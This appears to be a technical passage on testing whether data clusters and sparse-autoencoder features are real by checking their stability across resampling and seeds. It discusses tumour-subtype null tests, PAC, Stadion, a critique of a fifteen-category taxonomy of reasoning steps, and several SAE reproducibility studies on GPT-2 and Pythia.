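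Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues simulated data without groups to test whether crisp blocks require real ones. They spread about 300 samples evenly over a disc, gave each one 1,000 gene measurements that depended only on its position, and ran k-means on 250 random draws of 80% of the samples. The clusters looked highly stable, especially with $K$ from 2 to 4, and stability improved again at 7 or 8, so a researcher could easily have reported eight subtypes.

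They then arranged 100 samples in a square grid. A split into four clusters was now very stable, and splits into two or three were less so. They suggest that the corners anchor the four-way split. The agreement came from the outline of the data, which fits the theory of k-means, since a square has one best division into four quarters but two equally good divisions into halves.

### Null data with the same correlations

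A disc and a square are artificial, so Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues also built null data (data without clusters, used for comparison) that resembled the real tumours. They were mainly concerned with correlation between genes. If two genes rise and fall together, the samples form an elongated cloud, which is easier to cut into stable pieces than a round one. Null data made from independent random numbers lack this elongation, so they are too easy a comparison.

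They started with 202 glioblastomas and 1,740 genes. Principal component analysis gives a matrix $A$ of directions and a matrix $Y$ of scores, which locate each tumour along those directions. They replaced each column of $Y$ with random draws from a bell curve that had the same standard deviation $s_i$, and converted the result back into gene measurements:

$$Y^{\text{null}}_{\cdot i} \sim N(0, s_i^2), \qquad Q = Y^{\text{null}} A^{\top}$$

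The simulated tumours in $Q$ have the same expected covariance between genes as the real ones, because the original scores are uncorrelated. But they come from a single bell-shaped distribution, so any clusters in them are arbitrary.

Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues made 50 such datasets and examined a typical one in detail. Its heat maps showed crisp clusters at $K = 2$, 3 and 4, and the four blocks were as clean as those of the real glioblastomas. Because data without subtypes gave the same picture, the heat map was not evidence for the four subtypes. The researchers did not conclude that the subtypes are false, and two other measures of clustering did find more structure in the real tumours than in the null data.

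Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues also showed that a common way of confirming subtypes in new patients can give a positive result when no subtypes exist. Researchers choose the genes that best distinguish the clusters in one dataset, then check whether those genes form the same blocks in a second. Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues split their typical null dataset into four clusters, selected 551 distinguishing genes, and plotted those genes in nine other null datasets. The four-block pattern appeared in all nine. Genes correlated in one dataset tend to be correlated in the next, so the pattern returns whether or not there are subtypes.

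Researchers who cluster single cells by gene activity have a similar problem. *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data* (2025) notes that most popular clustering tools in the field don't test their results for statistical significance. Testing individual genes afterwards doesn't solve this, because the same data is used to form the clusters and to test for differences between them. Ramseier, Navia and colleagues warn against this "double-dipping" in *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing*. For example, suppose the activity of one gene follows a single bell curve across 200 cells, and a researcher splits the cells at the mean. The two halves differ by about 19 standard errors, when 2 would normally count as significant, although there is only one kind of cell.

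### Testing published subtypes

Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues' remedy included a new score, the proportion of ambiguous clustering (PAC). It is the share of pairs of tumours with a consensus index between 0.1 and 0.9, so a low PAC means nearly all pairs are clustered together almost always or almost never. With 202 tumours there are 20,301 pairs, and a PAC of 0.05 would leave about 1,000 of them ambiguous. In simulations with two to six real clusters, choosing the number of clusters with the lowest PAC gave the right answer more often than the other methods they tried. The original area calculation tended to give three clusters even when there were four, five or six.

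PAC is used to choose among values of $K$ from 2 upwards, so it can't show that there are no clusters. Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues therefore recommended first testing whether the data are more clustered than null data with the same correlations. *M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) turned this advice into a formal test. It generates 100 such null datasets, runs consensus clustering on each, and estimates how often a single bell-shaped cloud would yield a PAC as low as the real one.

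The comparison also corrects a bias in PAC. When John and colleagues ran consensus clustering on data from a single cloud, PAC kept falling as $K$ rose, so the lowest score was at 10, the largest value they tried. The same happened with the glioblastomas. This is probably because, with more clusters, most pairs of samples are almost always put in different clusters, which counts as agreement.

They applied the test to seven published datasets, most of them from The Cancer Genome Atlas:

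| Dataset | Published subtypes | $K$ with the lowest p-value | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | 4 | 4 | 0.00059 |
| Ovarian cancer | 4 | 5 | 0.0078 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 2 | 0.0018 |
| Diffuse glioma | 4 | 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Pheochromocytoma (an adrenal tumour) | 4 | 6 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Breast cancer (microRNA) | 7 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Lupus | 7 | 3 | 0.15 |

The glioblastoma subtypes passed, although their heat map had been no better than that of a null dataset. In the breast cancer and lupus data, John and colleagues found no significant evidence of clusters. The seven subtypes reported in each of these datasets came from other clustering methods, so the two failures aren't evidence against consensus clustering in particular. John and colleagues suggest that the lupus subtypes are better described as parts of a noisy spectrum.

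A low p-value shows only that the data are unlikely to come from a single bell-shaped cloud. A skewed or curved cloud with no separate groups could also produce one. John and colleagues add that the test doesn't formally compare one $K$ with another, and that a significant result doesn't guarantee that the same clusters will appear in new patients. The ovarian result is also weaker than it looks, because John and colleagues tried nine values of $K$, and a strict correction for that would raise its p-value to 0.07.

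Even for glioblastoma, the number of subtypes depends on the method. *Integrative Subtype Discovery in Glioblastoma Using iCluster* combined several kinds of molecular data from the same project and found three subtypes. These resembled the Proneural, Classical and Mesenchymal subtypes, and none corresponded to the Neural subtype.

### Scoring each cluster separately

Some clusters in a dataset can be distinct while others are arbitrary, and a single score for the whole clustering hides the difference. The statistician Christian Hennig proposed a score for each cluster in 2007. He describes it in R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the manual page for his software. The software resamples the data, usually 100 times, clusters each new version, and finds the new cluster most similar to each original cluster $C$. Similarity is the Jaccard index:

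$$J(C, D) = \frac{|C \cap D|}{|C \cup D|}$$

If a cluster has 100 points and its closest match $D$ contains 80 of them plus 10 others, the index is 80/110, or 0.73. The cluster's stability is the average index over all the runs, much as the reappearance probability measures the stability of an SAE feature.

Hennig advises against trusting clusters that average below 0.6. A cluster that averages between 0.6 and 0.75 may indicate a pattern, but it is very uncertain which points belong to it. A valid, stable cluster should reach 0.75, and a highly stable one 0.85. But he warns that inflexible methods can produce clusters that are "stable but not valid". For example, if k-means split 10,000 evenly spread points into two halves, each half would score above 0.99.

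### Stable clusters that don't split stably

Hennig's score also can't show that $K$ is too small, since two groups that k-means always merges form a very stable cluster. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by requiring both that a good clustering be stable and that no cluster in it have a stable division of its own.

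Their score, Stadion, is the difference between two stabilities. To measure the first, they add random noise to every data point, cluster the noisy data, and compare the result with the original clustering. They average the agreement $s$ over $D$ noisy copies $X_d$:

$$\text{Stab}_B(X, K) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} s\big(\mathcal{C}_K(X),\, \mathcal{C}_K(X_d)\big)$$

For $s$ they use the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for random ones. They then take each cluster $C_k$ on its own, divide it into 2, 3 and so on up to 10 parts, and measure the stability of those divisions in the same way. With $N_k$ of the $N$ points in cluster $k$, and $\Omega$ the set of numbers of parts, the score is

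$$\text{Stadion}(K) = \text{Stab}_B(X,K) - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{K' \in \Omega}\text{Stab}_B(C_k, K')$$

In the earlier example of three tight groups at 0, 2 and 10, every run with $K = 2$ joins the first two, so the first term is high. But the joined cluster splits just as reliably into its two groups, which raises the second term and lowers the score. With $K = 3$, the clusters are still stable, and any further split has to cut through a group, so the second term is low. With $K = 4$, the clustering itself has to cut through a group, so the first term falls. Mourer and colleagues ran their method on a similar dataset. With moderate noise, one, two and three clusters were all perfectly stable, but Stadion was highest for three.

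They use noise because resampling a large dataset has too little effect. When the 10,000 evenly spread points were resampled, only about 33 switched clusters. If each point instead moves by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, about 500 (5%) cross the boundary, and that percentage stays the same however large the sample is. If there were two real groups with a wide enough gap between them, no points would cross.

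Hennig, by contrast, found that adding noise to every point worked poorly. The amount of noise may explain the disagreement. By default, his software adds little noise compared with the spread of the data, whereas Mourer and colleagues increase the noise from zero until a single cluster becomes the best answer. They then use either the highest score or the average over all noise levels.

Their benchmark covered 73 artificial datasets and 7 real ones with known classes. They ranked each method by how closely its chosen clustering matched those classes. For k-means on the artificial data, the version of Stadion that takes the highest score had an average rank of 6.02, where lower is better. The best conventional index averaged 6.62, and two older stability methods averaged 7.93 and 10.99. Always choosing the true $K$ averaged only 6.47, because k-means can find a poor clustering even with the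 right number of clusters. With Ward's hierarchical clustering, however, the best conventional index did better than Stadion on the real data.

Stadion also gave $K = 1$ on all five artificial datasets without clusters. Ordinary stability can't identify this case, because a single cluster is always perfectly stable. But those datasets had at most ten dimensions and simple shapes, such as a cube or the surface of a ball, so they are a much easier test than null data with the correlations of 1,740 genes. The benchmark was also weighted towards data that the algorithms could cluster well. Mourer and colleagues were surprised by "how difficult it is to find real-world data that are clusterable", and had to transform most of their real datasets before the known classes formed clusters.

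## A fifteen-category taxonomy of reasoning steps

Researchers have also used agreement between runs to defend a classification of language models' reasoning steps. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences that models write while solving a problem into categories, such as recalling a formula or stating a conclusion. They then retrained one of their SAEs from several seeds and got nearly the same features each time. The version they posted in October 2025 did not include this test.

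Venhoff and colleagues study thinking models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Each one starts as a base model trained only to predict text. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct answers, or by distillation, in which it imitates reasoning written by another model. Venhoff and colleagues need a list of reasoning steps to find out what this extra training adds.

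### From sentences to categories

The 2025 version used 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions on subjects from law to physics. The researchers split each thinking model's answers into sentences, about 430,000 in all. For every sentence, they averaged the activation vectors of its words at one layer, then trained a TopK SAE on the averages with three features active at a time. They assume that a sentence involves one to three kinds of reasoning.

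The dictionaries have between 5 and 50 features, whereas SAEs for language models usually have thousands. The small size is meant to force the SAE to learn broad types of reasoning and leave out details of language. A separate language model names each feature by reading 100 of the sentences that activate the feature most strongly and 100 random ones from the same cluster, then writing a title and a description.

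The researchers set the number of categories themselves. In their words, "the dictionary size sets the number of distinct reasoning mechanisms we expect". For each of nine thinking models they tried six layers and ten sizes, and scored all 60 taxonomies on three measures, with a language model as the judge:

- Consistency is how accurately the judge can tell a category's sentences from others, given only the title and description.
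- Completeness is how well sentences fit the category assigned to them, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- Independence is the share of category pairs that the judge rates less than 0.5 similar, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers averaged the three scores and rescaled the results within each model, so a high score means a taxonomy did well compared with others for the same model. Scores tended to rise with the number of categories, so the researchers looked for the elbow, where the rise slows, much as Monti and colleagues did with consensus clustering. They put it at 10 to 20 categories overall, but lower for some models, and chose taxonomies of 5, 10 or 15 categories.

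Choosing the number of categories by looking for an elbow leaves room for judgement. For the smallest distilled model, the 2025 version lists 25 categories from layer 4, and the 2026 version lists 15 from the same layer. The categories also seem to get finer as the dictionary grows. A five-category taxonomy for one distilled model puts arithmetic and algebra under "Numeric Computation", while a 15-category taxonomy for a larger one has "Evaluating Expressions", "Intermediate Numerical Computations" and "Computational step initiation". The models also differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but we would expect this pattern if the dictionary size determined the number of categories.

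### The stability test

The researchers ran the test on ORZ-7B, a thinking model trained by RL. They trained a 15-feature SAE on layer 16 with each of five seeds, which gives ten pairs of runs. They aligned the features of each pair one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm and counted two features as matched if their cosine similarity was above 0.7. On average, 93.3% of features matched, and the mean cosine similarity was 0.886.

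That is 14 features out of 15 in a typical comparison. Each run takes part in four comparisons, so it has about four failed matches. The number of its features that recur in all the other runs then ranges from 11, if a different feature fails each time, to 14, if the same one always fails.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the taxonomy is "driven primarily by the underlying activation geometry rather than by seed randomness". For this dictionary, the claim about the seed is well supported. The runs reached similar directions even though they stopped training at different points, from epoch 17 to epoch 35 (an epoch is one pass through the data).

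But even a cloud of points with no groups in it has an "activation geometry", including the directions in which it is long or short. All five runs also used the same dictionary size, limit of three active features, layer, questions and averaging over sentences, and any of these could have shaped the categories. So the result is compatible with fifteen kinds of reasoning step, with five, or with a continuum that the SAE divides into fifteen pieces.

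A more practical problem is that the steering experiments use a different dictionary from the one tested. For ORZ-7B, they rely on ten categories from layer 20.

### How much agreement to expect from fifteen features

The researchers compare their 93.3% agreement with the roughly 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for large SAEs, and say the difference fits Paulo and Belrose's observation that smaller dictionaries share more features. But that observation weakens the researchers' own conclusion. If small dictionaries generally agree more, the high agreement at 15 features may be due to the size and provide little evidence about reasoning. The researchers ran the test only at 15 features, so they have no result at another size to compare it with.

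Chance alone can't explain the result if the features could point anywhere in a space of thousands of dimensions, but it could explain much more if they were confined to a few. If two runs each scattered 15 features at random over the same three dimensions, any given feature would have a 91% chance of having a cosine above 0.7 with at least one feature in the other run. In ten dimensions, the chance would be 12%. The agreement expected by chance therefore depends heavily on how many dimensions the sentence averages mostly vary in.

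Venhoff and colleagues write that such a small SAE dictionary is "forced to learn the subspace components that best explain the variance". PCA does something similar, and repeated runs of PCA agree whatever the data.

A small example shows how this can produce agreement without categories. Take a single bell-shaped cloud in a plane, three times as long as it is wide, and a dictionary of two features with one active at a time. Each point uses whichever feature it projects onto more strongly, in either direction. If the two features lie at an angle $\theta$ on either side of the long axis, the average squared length they capture is

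$$9\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta + \frac{12}{\pi}\sin\theta\cos\theta$$

The expression is largest at about 12.8 degrees, where it reaches 9.43 of the 10 available, and no other pair of directions does as well. Every run that finds this optimum therefore returns the same two features, which match across runs with a cosine of 1. If the cloud were round, any two perpendicular directions would be equally good, and different seeds would give different answers. Agreement between runs therefore depends on the shape of the cloud, and neither cloud contains categories.

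The two features in this example are 25.5 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.90, so they would count as a match even if someone paired them the wrong way round. To rule this out in a real dictionary, we need to know how similar its features are to one another. The 2025 version describes these cosines as very high, "near 1.0", which would make the 0.7 threshold almost meaningless. I suspect this is a mistake and the researchers meant that the features were nearly perpendicular. Features that were almost parallel would either all match or all fail to match, which is hard to reconcile with 14 out of 15 matching. Reporting the average cosine of unmatched pairs next to the 0.886 would show which reading is correct.

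### What the other evidence supports

The grading scores instead support the claim that people can recognise the categories. Venhoff and colleagues checked the language-model judges against human annotators and found strong agreement. For ORZ-7B, 14 of 15 categories matched a human-written label. But a judge could also learn to recognise slices of a continuum, so good scores don't show that the categories are separate or that there are fifteen of them. The prompt for writing descriptions also asks what each category excludes, which probably makes the categories look more independent.

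People may also be recognising types of sentence more than types of reasoning. Many of the descriptions list typical opening words. One of the ten categories used for ORZ-7B is "Outline Headings", described as sentences that "do not convey substantive analytical content".

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this possibility on much larger SAEs, with at least 16,384 features. In each of 22 set-ups, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text, then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the set-up. In the set-up with the lowest share, 45 of the 100 features became more active, but only 23 showed a large effect. The researchers then looked more closely at 248 of the features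 that did not become more active. For these, a language model wrote ordinary text that activated the features and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the 248 met the paper's strict definition of a reasoning feature.

These features came from a different kind of SAE and a different selection method, so the percentages don't apply to a 15-feature dictionary. But Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason why sparse methods may favour fixed cues, such as the word "wait", over reasoning that takes many forms. Training runs with different seeds could all learn such a cue.

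The steering experiments give the strongest evidence that the categories are useful. Venhoff and colleagues build a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the thinking model helps to guide it. Where the two models would choose the same next word or word fragment, the hybrid keeps it. Where they differ, the SAE reads the thinking model's activations and picks the most active category, and the hybrid adds a vector for that category to the base model's activations. The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

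$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{thinking} - \text{base}}$$

Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four RL-trained models and 11% for the four distilled ones. The RL hybrids steered only about 5–12% of the text. The researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use abilities its base model already has, while distillation adds new ones.

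The researchers use the SAE only to sort moments in the text into groups. They train a new vector for each category because the directions an SAE finds explain variance but need not cause behaviour. The experiments therefore don't test the SAE's own directions. The distilled models' taxonomies scored about as well as the others, but steering with them recovered little, so a good score doesn't predict successful steering.

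An ablation in the 2025 version shows how much the sorting contributed for one pair of models on 500 problems:

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4% |
| One general vector, no categories | 76.8% |
| General vector plus random vectors | 77.2% |
| General vector plus categories picked at random | 77.8% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |
| Thinking model | 86.4% |

Choosing the right category rather than a random one added 6.6 points of the total 21-point gain, which is evidence that the categories carry useful information. However, none of these set-ups tests a rival taxonomy, such as one with five categories or fifty. The result also depends on the method. This pair recovered 91% of the gap in the 2025 version and about 20% in the 2026 version, which used more benchmarks and set the steering strength differently.

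The evidence for the paper's main claim, about what RL teaches, is therefore the steering results, and the claim could still hold if fifteen were the wrong number of categories. The evidence that the categories make sense to people comes from the graders. The stability test supports the narrower claim that another researcher who repeated the training with the same settings would get much the same dictionary.

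### Controls that would decide the matter

The most obvious control is to repeat the five-seed test at all ten sizes from 5 to 50. If agreement stayed high up to 15 features and then dropped sharply, that would be some evidence for fifteen categories, since a similar drop was evidence for the right number of clusters in Bubeck and co-authors' simulations. A steady decline from 5 upwards would suggest that 15 is nothing special. Agreement at a small size wouldn't be enough to show that the size is right, because k-means can be stable with too few clusters.

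Repeating the test on another model would show whether the high agreement is peculiar to ORZ-7B. Researchers could also check whether two models have the same categories by running the same sentences through both and matching features that activate on the same ones. They can't compare the features' directions directly, because the models have different activation spaces. Shared categories might still reflect the questions. For example, several of the taxonomies have a category for legal reasoning, which might not appear if none of the questions involved law.

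The most informative control would be data with the same covariance but no categories, like the null data that Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues built for tumours. Researchers could build such data from the sentence averages, train five SAEs with 15 features on it, and match the features as before. If 80% of them matched, the likelihood ratio for a recurring feature could be at most 1.25, which would raise a 50% probability of a real category only to 56%. If 20% matched, the 93.3% would be much harder to explain by covariance alone, although a skewed or curved cloud of data points could still account for it, as with the tumours.

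## Language-model dictionaries trained from many seeds

The fifteen-feature dictionary was nearly the same for every seed. Dictionaries for language models usually have thousands of features, and two runs may share fewer than half of them. An auditor who trusts only recurring features would then discard most of a dictionary, so it matters what the discarded features do.

### Nine runs on a small model

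Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia 160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and differed only in their starting weights. Under their strict matching rule, two runs shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a model fifty times larger.

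The cosines of the matched pairs formed two groups, one high and one low. The two features in a high-cosine pair responded to similar text, while those in a low-cosine pair were usually unrelated. Paulo and Belrose call a feature without a true counterpart an orphan.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. In a typical run, about 35% of the features were orphans, meaning they had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each other run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would have been absent from all eight. Features must therefore differ widely in how often they reappear. The share of orphans fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

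Many orphans were interpretable. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and Paulo and Belrose tested how well the description predicted which texts would activate it. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but some orphans scored very well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a run can lack an interpretable feature that another run has.

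Overlap fell when dictionaries were larger or more features were active, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose see the search for features as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can be divided further. On this view, an orphan can be as useful as a shared feature, and there is no special reason to say that the network "truly" uses one rather than the other.

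### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained their 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Roughly half of the features were stable (at least 0.95) and about a tenth were unstable (at most 0.05).

The 0.75 is compatible with the 42% on Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, a looser rule, and their dictionary was half the size and came from a different model. The share of unstable features also varied between their own set-ups, from 0.5% in a late layer of Google's Gemma-2 2B to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia 160M with a 65,536-feature dictionary.

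Stable and unstable features tended to respond to different things. Descriptions of unstable features often mentioned spelling patterns, such as words that begin with "Tor", while descriptions of stable ones more often mentioned phrases or grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the unstable features' descriptions and 11% of the stable ones'. GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

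Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each group matters to reconstruction. They set a group $M$ of features to zero and measured the explained variance of what was left:

$$\text{EV}(M) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}^{(-M)}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\hat{h}^{(-M)}$ is the reconstruction without group $M$, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation vector. The researchers also put the reduced reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. The unstable group then fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable group, but removing it did much less damage on both measures.

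When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. Agreement between runs nearly disappeared when they used an untrained GPT-2, so it depends on something GPT-2 learned.

### A few unstable features with large effects

Averages over randomly chosen features can hide a small group of very important ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, removed features one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with 27 of 50 random features.

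They trace this to massive activations, which are huge values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few positions in the text. These values stretch the data so far in one direction that the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer. Every run has to reconstruct this direction, but there are many ways to do it. Let $v$ be the direction, $u$ any direction at right angles to it, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ two features at an angle $\theta$ on either side of $v$:

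$$a_{1,2} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u, \qquad c\,v = \frac{c}{2\cos\theta}\,(a_1 + a_2)$$

The sideways parts cancel, so the pair rebuilds $c\,v$ as exactly as a single feature along $v$ would. The TopK loss is the same for every choice of $u$ and $\theta$, and different seeds lead to different choices. In GPT-2, about 65 features per run together rebuilt $c\,v$. Removing one of them leaves the sideways parts of the others uncancelled, which makes predictions worse. In four models, removing only a feature's sideways part caused 88–100% of the harm that removing the whole feature did.

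Delisle and Tan then removed this component from the activations before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features now recurred, but the share for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations therefore explain why the most important features are unstable, but not why instability is so common overall.

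An auditor who discarded all 47 features would lose a direction that appears in every run and that the network depends on, even though each feature is an arbitrary piece of it and means little on its own.

### How unstable features can span a stable subspace

The same thing can happen in a plane or a larger subspace. Suppose a first run has three features in a plane, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and a second run has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Any point in the plane is a non-negative combination of two neighbouring features from either run, so both runs can reconstruct it perfectly. But every feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so none matches even though both sets span the same plane. The uniqueness theorem for dictionaries doesn't apply here, because three directions in a plane are never linearly independent and different codes can produce the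 same vector.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such subspaces in GPT-2. They measured how many dimensions a group of features effectively fills, using the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the matrix of their directions:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If the features spread equally over $m$ dimensions and no others, the effective rank is $m$. In groups of equal size, the effective rank was about 500 for unstable features and about 620 for stable ones, out of 768 dimensions. The main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own main directions did.

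Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would capture 65% of a typical vector's squared length. In a second, more convincing test, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise one run's unstable features by their directions, and it worked almost as well on other runs. But it was only moderately accurate, with an F1 score of about 0.7 (1 is perfect).

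Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data to show that a shared subspace is enough to produce instability. The data had 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane, which they call a rank-2 block. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly from every seed, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25.

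That figure is lower than the plane alone would explain. The 0.7 threshold accepts directions across a quarter of the circle. If a second run had placed 20 features at random angles in the plane, a first-run feature in the plane would have had a 99.7% chance of having a match. Many of the learned features probably pointed partly out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the learned block overlapped between seeds clearly more than expected by chance, which is a weaker result than finding the same plane each time. They also say that the model shows one way instability can arise, but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real network arises that way.

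Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give a related explanation for concepts with many values in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and those for colours and temperatures lie on other curved shapes. They call these shapes manifolds. Moving an activation from one value's region towards another's changed the model's output smoothly, so the network appears to use the shape.

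An SAE can represent such a shape in two ways. Bhalla and colleagues say that it captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ if one small, fixed set $S^{*}$ of features reconstructs every point on it to within some error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i \in S^{*}} z_i(x)\,a_i\Big\| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{M}$$

Two or three features could be enough to represent a circle. Alternatively, the features can tile the manifold, each active over only a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two that they call dilution, in which many overlapping features respond to parts of the same shape.

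Neither way determines the individual features. One run might have a feature for Monday and Tuesday where another has one for Tuesday and Wednesday, and both could describe the circle equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is a natural reason for runs to disagree. On their account, the circle is real in the sense that the network computes with it, but the individual features are arbitrary segments of it. Comparing single features would then miss the circle even though every run had captured it.

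They propose looking for groups of features instead, by fitting a statistical model of which features tend to fire together and which exclude each other. In synthetic data, the resulting groups matched the true manifolds. For concepts of this kind, matching groups between runs would be a fairer test than matching features one by one.

### Why studies disagree about L1 and TopK

Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is the most consistent. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also reports that L1 training was more consistent than TopK in all its comparisons. But Song and colleagues found TopK to be the most consistent of seven types, with a PW-MCC of about 0.8, and standard L1 training the least.

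| Study and model | Measure of agreement | TopK | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Features that return in at least 95% of runs | 52% | 81% |
| Delisle and Tan, GPT-2 | Top 50 features with a counterpart in another run | 5.5% | 100% |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia 160M | PW-MCC | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Song and colleagues, Gemma-2 2B | PW-MCC | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Part of the conflict probably comes from dead features, which never or almost never fire. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, and nothing makes a dead feature point the same way in two runs. If 60% of an SAE's features are live and match with an average cosine of 0.8, and the other 40% are dead and match with an average of 0.1, PW-MCC is 0.52. Song and colleagues say that rarely active features lowered the score of their L1 SAEs, while their TopK SAEs had few dead features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with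 an extra loss term that revives features after they stop firing, so dead features should have affected their results much less.

The two studies also used different sparsity settings. Song and colleagues tried several sparsity levels for each type and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia, the best TopK setting was 20 active features, the lowest they tried, and the best L1 setting was the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger penalty might have scored higher. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two types at nearly the same sparsity, with 64 active features for TopK and 62 for L1. They also found that TopK was more stable with fewer active features, so Song and colleagues' setting of 20 favours TopK.

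Duplicate features can also distort the scores. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, found many near-identical features in ReLU SAEs, the type trained with an L1 penalty, and many dead ones in some TopK SAEs. If matching allows several features to share a partner, ten copies of one commonly learned direction can count as ten matches. Choi and colleagues also warn that earlier studies are hard to compare because they differ in dictionary size, sparsity and training. They tested six existing types of SAE under the same conditions on two language models and two vision models, and none did well on agreement of both directions and activations.

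So the rankings measure different things. At equal sparsity and with few dead features, L1 training seems to give more reproducible features. If we count the whole dictionary, including dead features, TopK can rank higher.

The stability of L1 training comes with worse reconstruction. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the L1 SAE left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for the TopK SAE. Even with 91 active features, the L1 SAE explained slightly less variance than a TopK SAE with 32.

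Delisle and Tan's two-feature example shows why an L1 penalty makes runs agree. One feature along $v$ needs a strength of $c$ to rebuild $c\,v$, while the pair needs a total strength of $c/\cos\theta$, which is twice as much at 60 degrees. The TopK loss is the same for both solutions, but the L1 penalty is larger for the pair, so it favors the single feature in every run. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. The mechanism is not quite as simple as in the example, because most of the top features still pointed only partly along $v$, and the runs now agreed on those features too.

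Agreement produced this way is weaker evidence that the features are real, because the penalty favours the solution with the smallest total strength whether or not the network uses it.

### Features in crowded regions return more often

Training many SAEs is expensive, so Lim and colleagues asked whether a single run contains enough information to predict which of its features will return. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M and calculated six statistics for each feature. One of these, neighbour crowding, is the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary:

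$$\text{crowding}(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N_{10}(i)} \cos(a_i, a_j)$$

The researchers scored each statistic by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5. Crowding alone scored 0.816, firing frequency 0.610, and all six statistics together 0.869. More crowded features tended to be more stable, which the researchers had not expected. They thought every seed would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices.

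They offer two explanations. Crowded regions may hold important concepts that every run uses capacity to represent, while isolated features may be accidents of the starting weights. Or a crowded region may be a subspace that every run fills with features, so any feature in it has some neighbour within 46 degrees in the other run, even if the two are not the same feature.

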